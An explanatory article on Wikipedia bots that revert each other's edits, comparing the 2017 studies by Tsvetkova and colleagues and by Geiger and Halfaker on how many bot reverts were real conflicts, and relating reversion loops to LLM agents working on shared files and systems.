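# Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits, and what they tell us about AI agents in shared workspaces

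## What are Wikipedia's bots, and what does it mean for one to undo another?

Wikipedia bots are programs that edit Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write. Each bot has a human operator who is responsible for it. The bots usually do separate tasks and don't interfere with each other. Occasionally one bot undoes another's edit, the second bot undoes that change, and they continue until somebody notices.

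One such exchange took place in July 2016 on the English article "Foreign relations of the Central African Republic". A bot called Cyberbot II was supposed to find references with dead web links and add a link to a saved copy at the Internet Archive. Because of a bug, it deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, a bot that repaired broken references, put the missing text back, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, found a run of 41 reversals on that page in four days. The two bots reversed each other 396 times across the 15 pages that the bug affected, even though their developers agreed about what the references should look like.

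### Who runs the bots, and what they do

Once an operator has launched a bot, it can edit without a person deciding on each change. Wikipedia's bot policy distinguishes bots on this basis from semi-automated tools, which help with an edit but leave the decision to a human. A bot edits from its own account, which normally has "bot" in its name. The account's page must identify the operator, who has to repair any damage the bot does. On English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee approves each task beforehand. Approved bots usually carry a flag that hides their edits by default from the list of recent changes that human editors watch. According to the policy, each bot edit gets less scrutiny than a human edit as a result.

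Most of the work is routine and done in bulk. ClueBot NG removes vandalism, InternetArchiveBot repairs dead links, and Cydebot moves articles from one category to another. By June 2024, ClueBot NG had made 6.4 million edits and AnomieBOT 6.3 million, according to Wikipedia's list of bots by number of edits. A few bots also write articles. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) gives the example of Lsjbot, which the linguist Sverker Johansson built to create pages in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. Largely because of such automated writing, the Cebuano Wikipedia now has more articles than any other except the English one, though it has relatively few active users.

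Estimates of the share of edits made by bots vary widely. The most recent, from Seets and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, is nearly 40% for 2024. That figure probably covers all language editions, because Seets and colleagues put the pace of editing at 5.7 edits a second, while Wikipedia's statistics page showed a little over two a second that spring, apparently for English alone. For the English edition, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, repeat an estimate of about 15% from a 2023 literature review. Geiger (2011), in *Critical Point of View*, reported a similar share, 16%.

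In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) reported that bots made about 15% of edits across all languages in 2014, so either automation has grown a lot since then or the two counts measure slightly different things. Small editions rely most on bots. In some endangered languages, bots have made more than half of all edits, and in a few, nearly all.

Wikipedia has a fairly small number of bots. Reeves and colleagues found 2,164 in English Wikipedia's bot category, but could match only 1,710 to account records. Geiger and Halfaker searched every language edition, included retired bots, and counted 6,522.

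### Page histories and reverts

Every Wikipedia page has a public record of its earlier versions, which Wikipedians call the "page history" or "edit history". According to Wikipedia's help page on page history, the record includes the date and time of each change, the username or internet address of whoever made it, and the editor's short explanation of it, called the edit summary. "Edit history" also suits other kinds of shared work, such as code or a database, where it means the record of who changed what and when.

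A revert is an edit that undoes another. The definition on Wikipedia's edit warring page includes edits that undo only part of someone's work. Researchers who count hundreds of thousands of reverts need a definition a computer can apply, so they mostly use a narrower one, the identity revert, an edit that restores the exact text of an earlier version.

The method is simple. A program takes the complete text of the page after each edit and computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a one-letter change almost certainly gives a different one. If a new version has the same hash as an older version, the page has gone back to that older state, and whatever came in between has gone. Simplified, and with made-up fingerprints, the start of the quarrel over the Central African Republic article would look like this:

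| Version | Editor | The reference | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a person | complete | 7c1e |
| 2 | Cyberbot II | part missing | b940 |
| 3 | AnomieBOT | complete | 7c1e |
| 4 | Cyberbot II | part missing | b940 |

Version 3 matches version 1, so AnomieBOT has reverted Cyberbot II. Version 4 matches version 2, so Cyberbot II has reverted AnomieBOT. When each bot's edit triggers the other's next edit, the bots are in a reversion loop, which appears in the data as two alternating fingerprints.

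Comparing hashes works in any language and needs no judgement about content, which is why Tsvetkova and colleagues could apply it to 13 editions. But if a bot undoes an edit and also fixes a comma, the hash is new and the revert isn't counted. When one edit undoes several others, researchers also have to choose which of them to count as reverted. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose the first, while Geiger and Halfaker chose the last. The choice makes no difference when two bots strictly take turns, because each revert undoes only one edit.

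The larger limitation is that a hash carries no information about why anyone restored the old text.

### Edit wars, and why one revert proves little

Human editors get into these exchanges too. Wikipedia calls it an edit war when editors who disagree about a page repeatedly override each other's changes, and being right doesn't excuse it. The best-known limit is the three-revert rule, which forbids an editor to make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, with exceptions for things like obvious vandalism. A first violation usually leads to a 24-hour block. An editor can also be edit warring well below that limit, since the rule is meant as a convenient threshold for stepping in and not as a definition.

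Wikipedia's policies apply to bot accounts as they do to any other account. Forty-one reverts in four days is about five a day for each program, more than the rule allows a person. Geiger described a bot named 3RRBot that scanned for violations and reported them to administrators.

A single revert may remove an obscenity, or it may be a normal step in a conversation, because Wikipedians encourage each other to make bold changes, undo the ones they dislike and then discuss them. Geiger and Halfaker point to earlier research by Aniket Kittur and colleagues, who found that large numbers of reverts strongly predicted conflict between human editors, but cautioned that one revert on its own doesn't indicate conflict. Repeated reverts between the same editors over the same text suggest an edit war.

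Bots that repeatedly revert each other are not necessarily in conflict. When an administrator locks a page against editing, a bot may add a notice saying so. When the lock expires, another bot removes the notice, which returns the page to exactly the text it had before. Under the hash test, the second bot has reverted the first. If administrators lock and unlock the page several times, its history looks like a long feud, although both bots have done what their operators wanted. Timing helps to distinguish such cases from real conflicts. A revert five minutes after an edit is far more likely to signal a clash than one five years later, when the rules or the facts may have changed.

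The two 2017 studies differ on how much weight to give these distinctions. Tsvetkova and colleagues read the reverts between bots as signs of disagreement, and Geiger and Halfaker replied that nearly all of these reverts were routine maintenance.

### Two kinds of link

Much of that argument turns on two chores that sound trivial and that produced most of the reverts in question.

An interwiki link connects an article to the article on the same subject in another language. The English page "Japan" links to the French page "Japon", for example. Until 2013, these links were stored as hidden lines in the text of each page, so every edition kept its own list of links to the others. If someone renamed the English article, bots had to correct the line on every other edition that pointed to it. If someone then changed the name back, the bots had to change those lines back too, which restored the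 old text and counted as a revert on each page. The links have since moved to Wikidata, a central database that all the editions share. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators of interwiki bots should now work there unless a task can't be done that way.

The other chore concerns redirects, pages that only forward the reader to another page. Someone who looks up "Obama" lands on "Barack Obama". Suppose an editor renames that article "Barack Hussein Obama". The old title becomes a redirect to the new one, so "Obama" now forwards to "Barack Obama", which forwards to "Barack Hussein Obama". Wikipedians dislike these double redirects, and many bots fix them by pointing the first page straight at the last.

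Now suppose another editor restores the original title a few months later. "Obama" points to "Barack Hussein Obama", which points to "Barack Obama", so there is a double redirect again. A second bot fixes it by making "Obama" point directly to "Barack Obama", which restores the original redirect. That is an identity revert of the first bot's edit, even though the two bots may be running the same code and any disagreement was between the two people who renamed the article.

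### Agents that share their work

*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) groups bots and AI agents together as algorithmically driven agents that interact with people, other bots and information on the web. This definition covers both a Wikipedia script that corrects redirects and a program that reads a bug report and rewrites the faulty code.

The second kind of program is an LLM agent, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that uses tools to carry out a task. Given its instructions, the model produces a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces the next command. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it.

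Several agents may work on the same things, either at once or one after another. The files, database records, documents and live systems that they can all read and change are their shared state. Two agents in one software project might undo each other's changes to it. The first, told to stop a test from failing, raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The second, told to make the program respond faster, lowers the limit back to 30, and the test fails again. If the first agent returns to the test with the same instructions, it has good reason to raise the limit again.

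Whether the agents go round again may depend on what they know about the earlier changes, and a record of those changes can sit in three places:

- **The model's current context.** This is the text the model has in front of it when it produces its next step: the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of recent commands. It has a maximum length, and a new session generally starts without the old one's contents.
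- **Notes the agent keeps.** An agent can write to a file or a memory store and read it in a later session. Notes of this kind usually cover what the agent itself did, and may leave out what others did in the meantime.
- **The edit history of the shared object.** Software projects normally have one, through version-control programs such as Git, and so do many document editors. A live system may have only a patchy log, or none that the agent has permission to open.

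Only the context directly affects what the model does next. A note or an edit history has no effect until its text enters the context, either because the agent looks it up or someone arranges for the agent to see it.

The Central African Republic article shows that a record alone does not stop bots from undoing each other's edits. The public page history listed every reversal, with names and times, and the programs still carried on. The record was also partly wrong. While the bug made Cyberbot II delete references, its edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources". Anyone who read only the summaries, human or machine, would have mistaken the damage for repairs. They would have had to compare the versions to find out what had happened.

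Shared code, shared documents and live systems are better places than Wikipedia to look for LLM agents undoing each other's work. Reeves and colleagues note that English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block LLM-generated content, with only narrow exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation.

LLM agents may do better there than the bots did. A conventional bot checks the page history only if its programmer wrote that step, whereas an LLM agent with the right access can look up a file's history unprompted, recognise that the last six changes cancel out, and stop to ask a person. But it might not look, or it might look and still decide that its own change is correct. Do LLM agents that share their work fall into the same loops as Wikipedia's bots, and how much does it help if they can see the earlier reversals?

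## What did the 2017 study of fighting bots find?

*Even good bots fight*, which Tsvetkova and colleagues published in PLOS ONE in February 2017, popularized the idea that Wikipedia's bots fight each other. The researchers found that bots seldom reverted each other, considering how much they edited. But when two bots did, the reverts often went both ways and could continue slowly for years. In *Even good bots fight and a typology of Internet bots*, co-author Yasseri (2017) called the paper the first to examine an ecosystem of internet bots at scale with hard data.

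### The data

The data covered 13 language editions from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 to a date between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on the edition. These included the four largest editions and smaller ones such as Hebrew, Czech and Persian. For each revert, the researchers knew who had reverted whom, when, and on which article, but not why.

To identify the bots, the researchers collected accounts whose names contained some spelling of "bot" and added accounts with active bot status, which gave them 6,627 candidates. If a candidate's user page linked to exactly one other account, they took that account to be the owner. They checked the rest by hand and found that most were vandals or ordinary human editors. This left 1,549 confirmed bots, each matched to its owner.

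The researchers counted bots with the same owner as one bot, since these were usually successive versions of one program, and they excluded reverts between a bot and its owner. They also separated out vandals, whom they defined as human editors whose every edit was reverted. They acknowledged that this group includes some newcomers who gave up after a bad start.

### Three measures of an exchange

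Tsvetkova and colleagues described the reverts between two editors as a running score. It starts at zero, goes up by one whenever editor A reverts editor B, and goes down by one whenever B reverts A. If A does all the reverting, a graph of the score climbs steadily. If the two take turns, it zigzags close to zero. Three numbers summarise the graph:

- Latency is the average of log₁₀(Δt), where Δt is the time in seconds between one revert and the next.
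- Imbalance is |a − b| / (a + b), where a is the number of times A reverted B and b is the number of times B reverted A. It runs from 0, when the two are even, to 1, when only one of them did any reverting.
- Reciprocity is the number of turning points divided by (a + b − 1). A turning point is a revert after which the other editor makes the next one.

Here is a made-up exchange of six reverts:

| Revert | Day | Who reverts whom | Score | Turning point? |
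|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A reverts B | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 10 | B reverts A | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 110 | A reverts B | 1 | no |
| 4 | 120 | A reverts B | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 121 | B reverts A | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 221 | A reverts B | 2 | (last revert) |

A made four of the reverts and B made two, so the imbalance is 2/6, or 0.33. There are four turning points out of a possible five, which gives a reciprocity of 0.8. The gaps are 10, 100, 10, 1 and 100 days. The logarithms of these gaps in seconds are 5.94, 6.94, 5.94, 4.94 and 6.94. Their average is 6.14, which corresponds to about 16 days. The ordinary average would be 44 days, but using logarithms keeps a few very long gaps from dominating the average.

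Two bots can revert each other equally often without taking turns. If A made three reverts in a row and B then made three, the imbalance would be 0, but the reciprocity would be only 0.2. If they strictly alternated, the imbalance would be 0 and the reciprocity 1 after any even number of reverts.

None of the formulas includes the page on which a revert happened. If bot A reverts bot B on the article about Estonia, and a year later B reverts A on the article about Niels Bohr, that counts as a turning point, although neither article has gone back and forth. Bots that edit hundreds of thousands of pages have many chances to revert each other in this way, so a high reciprocity score doesn't by itself show that two bots were in a loop.

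### How often bots reverted each other

On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the period, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Across the 13 editions, the bot average ranged from 24 on German Wikipedia to 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia.

Bots were also more likely than humans to return a revert. Among pairs with any reverts between them on English Wikipedia, 46% of bot pairs had at least one reciprocated revert, compared with 9% of human pairs. In the other editions, the figures were 43% to 60% for bots and 8% to 18% for humans, according to Tsvetkova and colleagues' supplementary table.

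But the same table also shows that bots rarely reverted each other relative to how much they edited. On English Wikipedia, reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of bots' edits, compared with an equivalent figure of 7.9% for humans, roughly 40 times as high. The average bot had many reverts because it made so many edits. Multiplying the averages by the number of accounts gives about 33,000 reverts between bots on English Wikipedia over the whole period, compared with nearly 13 million between humans.

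The number of edits also explains most of the difference between the German and Portuguese bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues' table suggests that a much smaller difference remains after adjusting for it, although they wrote that the difference disappears. Portuguese bots reverted other bots in about 0.6% of their edits, compared with about 0.4% for German bots. The Arabic edition had the highest rate, at 1.1%.

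Some of the gap between 46% and 9% may have the same cause, since two bots that meet on hundreds of pages have many more chances to return a revert than two people who meet once.

The number of reverts between bots grew over the decade. The share of bot pairs in which each bot had reverted the other stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the researchers concluded that bot owners hadn't become quicker at spotting conflicts. That follows only if these mutual reverts were conflicts, which Geiger and Halfaker disputed later that year.

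### How long the exchanges lasted

Successive reverts by two bots were typically about a month apart. For humans, there were three typical gaps: two minutes, 24 hours and a year. In *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), an interview published by the Oxford Internet Institute, Yasseri said that human conflicts heat up quickly and then die away, while the bots' reverts came in a steady flow that could last for years.

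The paper gives two reasons for the bots' slower pace. Human editors can use tools that alert them to changes on chosen articles, whereas bots work through articles systematically and may take a long time to return to any one of them. Wikipedia also limits how fast bots may edit, usually to one edit every ten seconds. The first reason is more plausible, since the limit still allows 8,640 edits a day and can't account for much of a one-month gap on its own.

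Few articles had more than ten reverts between bots. Those that did tended to be the same in every language, and included the articles on Pervez Musharraf, Uzbekistan, Belarus and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Humans fought most over local figures and topics, which differed between editions.

### Four types of exchange

To compare bots with humans more precisely, Tsvetkova and colleagues took the pairs with more than five reverts and sorted them by latency, imbalance and reciprocity. They used k-means clustering, a method that divides cases into a chosen number of groups so that each case lies close to the average of its group. With four groups, the English results were as follows:

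| Type | What happens | Bot pairs | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast unbalanced | One editor does nearly all the reverting, in quick succession | 20% | 43% |
| Slow unbalanced | One editor does nearly all the reverting, with long gaps | 28% | 14% |
| Somewhat balanced | Both revert, but one does so more | 40% | 19% |
| Well balanced | The two are nearly even and often alternate | 12% | 23% |

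The two balanced types combined were more common among bots than among humans in all 13 editions, which supports the claim that bots' reverts tend to go back and forth. But the well balanced type, the one a reversion loop would produce, was about twice as common among humans as among bots on English Wikipedia. It was also more common among humans in the German and Persian editions, and very slightly more common in the French one.

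The researchers warned against reading too much into the four types. One standard test, which looks for the point where adding groups stops improving the fit by much, favoured four. A second, which measures how clearly the groups are separated, indicated that the data didn't cluster well at all. The researchers kept the four groups as a convenient way to compare bots with humans and did not claim that the groups exist naturally.

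Bots in smaller editions had more balanced exchanges. Well balanced pairs made up 31% of bot pairs in the Hungarian edition and 29% in the Hebrew and Czech editions. This surprised Tsvetkova and colleagues, because coordination should be easier with fewer bots. They suggested that bots are more active in small editions and so run into each other more often. The kind of work may matter too. They noted that bots in small editions mostly add links between articles and languages, and link bots made most of the reverts.

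### The explanation the authors gave

Tsvetkova and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained interwiki links. The same few bots appeared repeatedly across the editions, among them Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot. Because the links moved to Wikidata in 2013, the researchers believed that the conflict they had measured had ended before they published.

The researchers thought the likely cause of the conflicts was the way Wikipedia organises its bots. Individual volunteers write and run them, with no formal way to coordinate with the owners of other bots. Language editions also have slightly different naming conventions, so two owners could have different ideas of what a correct link looked like. The researchers didn't test this explanation, for instance by asking the owners.

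English Wikipedia did have some formal oversight of bots. Geiger and Halfaker point out that its approvals committee has existed in some form since 2004, that operators have to answer complaints, and that any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot. The explanation is more convincing for disagreements between editions. Dozens of editions have their own bot policy and approval process, and a committee that approves a link bot for one edition may know little about the conventions of another.

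### What the authors concluded about AI

The paper opens with an anecdote from 2011, when two PhD students at Cornell University let two chatbots, Alan and Sruthi, talk to each other. Within a minute and a half, the chatbots were arguing about what each had just said, whether they were robots, and God. Tsvetkova and colleagues took this as an early sign that programs can come into conflict without anyone intending it. They argued that if bots as simple as Wikipedia's could produce complex interactions, the designers of more capable systems should pay attention, and they mentioned social media, cyber-security and self-driving cars.

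Floridi, the philosopher among the authors, said in the interview that without a framework that promotes collaboration, "not even good mechanisms ensure a good outcome". He found the reverts more worrying than human quarrels because the bots' owners had meant them to collaborate. Yasseri similarly said that the bots weren't competing and shared the goal of improving the encyclopedia.

The study gives this argument some support. Wikipedia's bots had approval and a common purpose but still undid some of each other's work over long periods. If owners did fail to notice, checking each bot separately was not enough.

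Two of the paper's other conclusions are weaker. One is that bots interact "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans". Latency, imbalance and reciprocity describe the pace and direction of past reverts, not how hard those reverts would have been to predict. Someone who knew both bots' rules could often have foreseen a loop.

The other is that bots behave differently in different cultures. In the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *Computer bots are like humans, having fights lasting years*, Yasseri compared them to an automated car that drives one way on a German autobahn and another way in the Tuscan hills. The editions did differ in their patterns of reverts. But the best-known difference, between the German and Portuguese bots, was mostly in how much they edited, and the study didn't separate the effect of culture from the effect of the work the bots did.

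"Even Good Bots Fight" also acknowledges that Wikipedia may not be representative of the internet, because it vets and monitors its bots and many other parts of the internet don't. Malicious bots elsewhere often cooperate well, because one operator runs many of them as a coordinated network.

### How the press told the story

Some of the exaggeration began with the University of Oxford press release. It described 105 reverts per English bot as "three times the rate of human reverts", but 105 is about 35 times the human average of 3. It also reported that the first revert between two bots came after a month on average, but in the paper a month is the typical gap between one revert and the next.

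News coverage emphasized conflict between the bots. *Study* (Hays, 2017), a story for the news agency UPI, reported that even "benevolent bots" bicker. SiliconANGLE's *Rogue intelligent agents?* (2017) reported that bots had been in "ongoing editing wars" for at least a decade, although the study's data stopped in 2011 and the researchers believed that the conflict had since ended.

Popular Science's *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other* reported the numbers more carefully than the press release did. It explained that the German and Portuguese bots differed because the Portuguese ones edited more, and it warned readers against thinking that the bots held grudges. But it also said "No one's around to police you", which leaves out the approvals committee and the administrators who can block a bot.

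According to Geiger and Halfaker, the paper, and especially the media coverage, portrayed the bots as out of control for lack of central governance. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a later article by researchers who also study Wikipedia's bots, referred to "media coverage of raging bot wars". Wikipedia seems to have been less alarmed. When Sutcliffe interviewed Yasseri and Floridi in June 2017, he mentioned that Wikipedia already knew about the reverts and considered them a minor problem, and Yasseri didn't dispute this.

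### Wikipedia's bots in later writing on AI

Tsvetkova and Yasseri, who co-wrote the 2017 study, returned to the subject with other colleagues in *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines. Wikipedia is one of its four main cases, alongside high-frequency trading, Twitter and Reddit. The review repeats the 2017 warning that simple programs can have unintended effects when there are many of them and they depend on each other. But it describes machines in general differently, calling their behaviour predictable, persistent and less adaptable than that of humans. This fits a reversion loop better than the earlier "unpredictable", since a bot stays in a loop because it keeps applying the same rule. The review also credits machines with handling large volumes of work, and recommends that engineers design AI explicitly for interactions with other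 machines.

*Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of systems that write Wikipedia content automatically, takes a milder view of the bots. It describes their interactions as largely collaborative and good for the site, though clashes occasionally force a developer to change or disable a bot. It still treats interaction between AI systems as an open problem, because a full article would probably need several automated writers working together, and every study in the review had tested its system alone.

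*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation on what can go wrong when AI agents interact, does not cite the 2017 study. It illustrates feedback loops with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading algorithms contributed to the fall. It also mentions two pricing bots on Amazon that kept adjusting their prices in response to each other in 2011, until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

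In these examples, prices moved further and further from where they had started, while two Wikipedia bots that revert each other keep returning a page to the same two versions. The report also covers this second pattern, under "cyclic behaviour", and notes that cycles aren't necessarily dangerous.

Hammond and colleagues also distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, in which their goals differ. If Yasseri was right that Wikipedia's bots all shared one goal, their reverts would count as miscoordination, despite being called fights.

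The report's own example of miscoordination is an experiment with language models. The researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A third model described each traffic scene, and the two trained models chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each trained model followed a rule that would have worked if the other had followed it too, much like two link bots with different naming conventions. Unlike the drivers, who had only a single encounter, the bots could return to the same page and repeat their mistake.

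## How many of those reverts were real conflicts?

Probably about one in 200 of those reverts was a real conflict, and at most about one in 25 was, according to Geiger and Halfaker, who repeated the study later in 2017 with newer and more detailed data. They concluded that nearly all the other reverts were routine maintenance, in which one bot replaced another's outdated edit.

The first study surprised both researchers, who had studied Wikipedia's bots for years. In almost a decade of research on how Wikipedia governs its bots, nobody had reported conflict on that scale. They began by looking up examples that the first team had given to journalists. Some clearly weren't conflicts, so they decided to check the rest.

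### Rebuilding the data

The data published by Tsvetkova and colleagues left out many details of each edit, so Geiger and Halfaker started again from Wikipedia's own database files. They covered the English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese editions from January 2001 to the end of 2016. They found 924,945 reverts of one bot by another. Of these, 561,936 were in encyclopedia articles, including 244,793 in English ones.

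The other 39% were on discussion pages, category pages and pages where Wikipedians organise their work. Many of these reverts simply cleared finished items from a list. On English Wikipedia, for example, anti-vandalism bots add suspected vandals to a page that administrators check, and other bots remove each entry once an administrator has dealt with it. That page alone accounted for 54,946 reverts. Both studies concentrated on articles.

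In all seven languages, reverts of other bots made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles. The yearly number of these reverts peaked in 2013 and then fell sharply. English articles had 13,512 in 2010, 99,694 in 2013 and 13,245 in 2016. In Chinese articles, the number fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016.

### Most reverts came late and went unanswered

The researchers first measured how long each edit lasted before another bot undid it. The median was 62 days across the seven languages, with 13 days in Japanese and 138 in English. The English median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 in 2016. An edit that lasts most of a year before a bot undoes it has probably gone out of date.

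They then counted how many times the same two bots had reverted each other on the same article:

| Reverts between two bots on one article | Share of English reverts | Share in all seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Two | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| More than two | 1.46% | 1.48% |

In 93.2% of cases on English Wikipedia, the bot that was undone never reverted the other bot on that article. The true figure could be slightly higher, because the researchers counted any second revert as a reply, even though the same bot may have made both. Only 1.46% of reverts belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts, where a reversion loop of any length would appear.

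Neither measurement was enough to identify conflicts. Two bots with incompatible rules might return to a page only once a year, while two that add and remove temporary notices might undo each other's edits for years without any conflict. The researchers therefore picked cases from the extremes and the middle of both distributions. For each one, they examined what had changed, what the bots' operators had said about it, what the approvals committee had authorised, and which Wikipedia rules applied at the time.

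### Xqbot and DarknessBot

Xqbot and DarknessBot were one of the pairs that the first study's researchers had mentioned in interviews. An account of the study on Columbia Engineering's website called their reverts "one of the most intense battles". Between 2009 and 2010, Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's, across 3,629 articles.

Both bots fixed double redirects. Geiger and Halfaker traced the history of one redirect, "Japan-United States relations" (with a hyphen), which had once been the article's title.

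| Date | Who acted | What they did | Where the hyphenated page then pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | A person | Renamed the article, replacing the hyphen with a dash | The title with a dash |
| 15 February 2009 | A second person | Renamed it again, adding spaces around the dash | Still the title without spaces, so there was a double redirect |
| Less than five hours later | Xqbot | Fixed the double redirect | The title with spaces |
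| 15 September 2009 | A third person | Renamed it again, removing the spaces | Still the title with spaces, so there was a double redirect |
| The same day | DarknessBot | Fixed the double redirect | The title without spaces |

One person's decision to remove two spaces led to 25 reverts under the hash test. The first was DarknessBot's revert of Xqbot. Fixing the article's many other redirects produced 24 more within a few minutes.

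(The text of the paper dates DarknessBot's edit to 15 September, while a table in it gives 15 November. September is more likely, because the text also puts the third person's change "almost exactly seven months" after the second person's.)

The two bots had different operators but ran the same code from pywikibot, a shared library for building Wikipedia bots, so it didn't matter which of them reached the page first. If Xqbot had got there before DarknessBot in September, it would have undone its own edit, and the revert wouldn't have looked like a conflict between two bots. The human editors may not have disagreed either, since the second and third both cited Wikipedia's style guide, which had apparently changed in the meantime.

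Each bot's edit was correct at the time. In the dispute over the Central African Republic article, by contrast, one bot kept removing text that should have stayed. The researchers counted a revert as a conflict between bots only if the bots' programming led them to make opposing changes to an article's content.

### Addbot and the move to Wikidata

The largest single group of reverts came from a planned migration. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits that dozens of other bots had made to English Wikipedia over several years. Geiger and Halfaker open their paper with a deliberately alarming account of this "20-day rampage" before explaining the migration.

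Wikipedia's interwiki links had just moved to Wikidata, so the old lists of links in each page's text were no longer needed. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that supports Wikipedia. On 14 February 2013, he asked the English approvals committee for permission to remove the lists. For each article, Addbot would look up the links stored on Wikidata and delete the matching ones from the page.

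The committee discussed the proposal and approved it within two days. Shoreland also got approval from other language editions and a global approval for editions too small to have their own process. He set up a central page where anyone could see which editions had agreed and when the bot would run. The bot finished the job without major objections.

The hash test recorded a revert wherever deleting the links returned a page to the exact text it had before another bot added them. The total of 146,614 exceeds the 99,694 reverts between bots that the researchers counted in English articles in all of 2013, so it presumably includes other kinds of page, such as categories.

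The first study's data ended before the move to Wikidata, but its method would have counted Addbot's edits as conflict. A count of reverts alone would suggest that fighting between bots peaked in the year of the move, though Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves believed that the move had ended most of it.

### Sorting half a million reverts

The case studies showed that some reverts were harmless, but not how many. There were far too many reverts to read individually, so Geiger and Halfaker used the edit summaries. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative summaries, and many contain standard phrases that identify the task.

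The researchers found a group of similar edits, wrote a search pattern to match their summaries, and checked a random sample of the matches to see whether they were the right kind of edit. They repeated this with the remaining edits and ended up with more than 60 patterns. For the final check, they sampled 1% of the reverts in each large category and 100 in each smaller one, and compared the page before and after each revert.

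The checks led to corrections. For example, one early pattern identified work on interwiki links by looking for a link with a language code in the edit summary. Some bots in the samples also linked to their own edition in summaries of unrelated work, so the researchers excluded those links.

These were the results for four of the seven languages, with some of the smaller categories combined:

| Type of revert in articles | English | German | Spanish | Japanese |
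|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing double redirects | 45.2% | 1.8% | 14.0% | 0.9% |
| Updating or removing interwiki links | 49.4% | 95.5% | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| Other routine work | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Identified bot fights | 1.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | none |
| Other edits with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| Not classified | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 5.1% |

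Reverts involving redirects and interwiki links together made up about 94% of the English total and 95.8% of the total across all seven languages. Other routine work included moving articles between categories and removing notices that no longer applied.

The timing of the reverts supports this classification. Most reverts involving redirects and links came months or years after the original edit, whereas reverts identified as fights peaked between a minute and a day after it. Reverts that removed notices about locked pages peaked at 7 and 30 days, the two periods for which administrators most often lock a page.

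The upper estimate of 4% counts every revert in the last three rows of the table as a conflict. Across all seven languages, those rows add up to 3.5%, which the researchers rounded up. Most of the unclassified reverts are probably routine too, so the true share is probably lower. The 3.5% is also an average, and the same calculation gives 2.9% for English, 5.2% for Japanese and 6.3% for Spanish, where the patterns left more edits unexplained.

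For the lower estimate, the researchers counted a revert from the same three rows only if the two bots reverted each other more than once on that page and the revert came within 180 days of the edit it undid. (One sentence in the paper reverses the time limit, but the notes to the data that Geiger and Halfaker released confirm that they kept the quick reverts.) That left 3,007 reverts over 16 years, or about 0.5% of the total.

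### Why the two studies disagree about reciprocity

Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots often returned each other's reverts, and did so more than humans. In the second study, only about 7% of reverts between bots on English Wikipedia had another revert by the same two bots on the same page. Neither paper explains the gap, but the main reason is probably that the first study counted a revert in return anywhere in the same language edition, while the second counted only those on the same page.

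Suppose that bots A and B both fix double redirects, and people rename two articles and later change the names back:

| Month | Page 1 | Page 2 |
|---|---|---|
| March | B updates the redirect | |
| April | | A updates the redirect |
| June | A restores the old redirect | |
| September | | B restores the old redirect |

By the first study's method, A has reverted B once and B has reverted A once. The pair has an imbalance of 0 and a reciprocity of 1, the same scores as two bots taking turns reverting each other on a single page. By the second study's method, there are two pages with one revert each, and no revert back on either page.

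Bots that edit many of the same pages will almost inevitably look reciprocal by the first method. If two bots never respond to each other and each revert is equally likely to come from either one, the chance that all n reverts go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. For five reverts, that is 1/16, so about 94% of such pairs would have a reciprocated revert by coincidence.

Xqbot and DarknessBot fit this explanation well. The reported figures come to a little over 3,700 reverts on 3,629 articles, so the great majority of those articles had only one revert. But the pair's imbalance works out at about 0.08, which means the two bots reverted each other almost equally often.

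Two other differences contribute to the gap. The first study measured reciprocity for pairs of bots, while the 7% is a share of reverts, so the results wouldn't match even if both studies had used the same rule about pages. The second study also covers the Wikidata migration, when bots removed huge numbers of links and there was no reason for other bots to restore them. But the migration doesn't explain much of the gap. If we exclude all the English article reverts from 2013 and assume that none of them got a reply, about 89% of the remaining reverts would still have gone unanswered.

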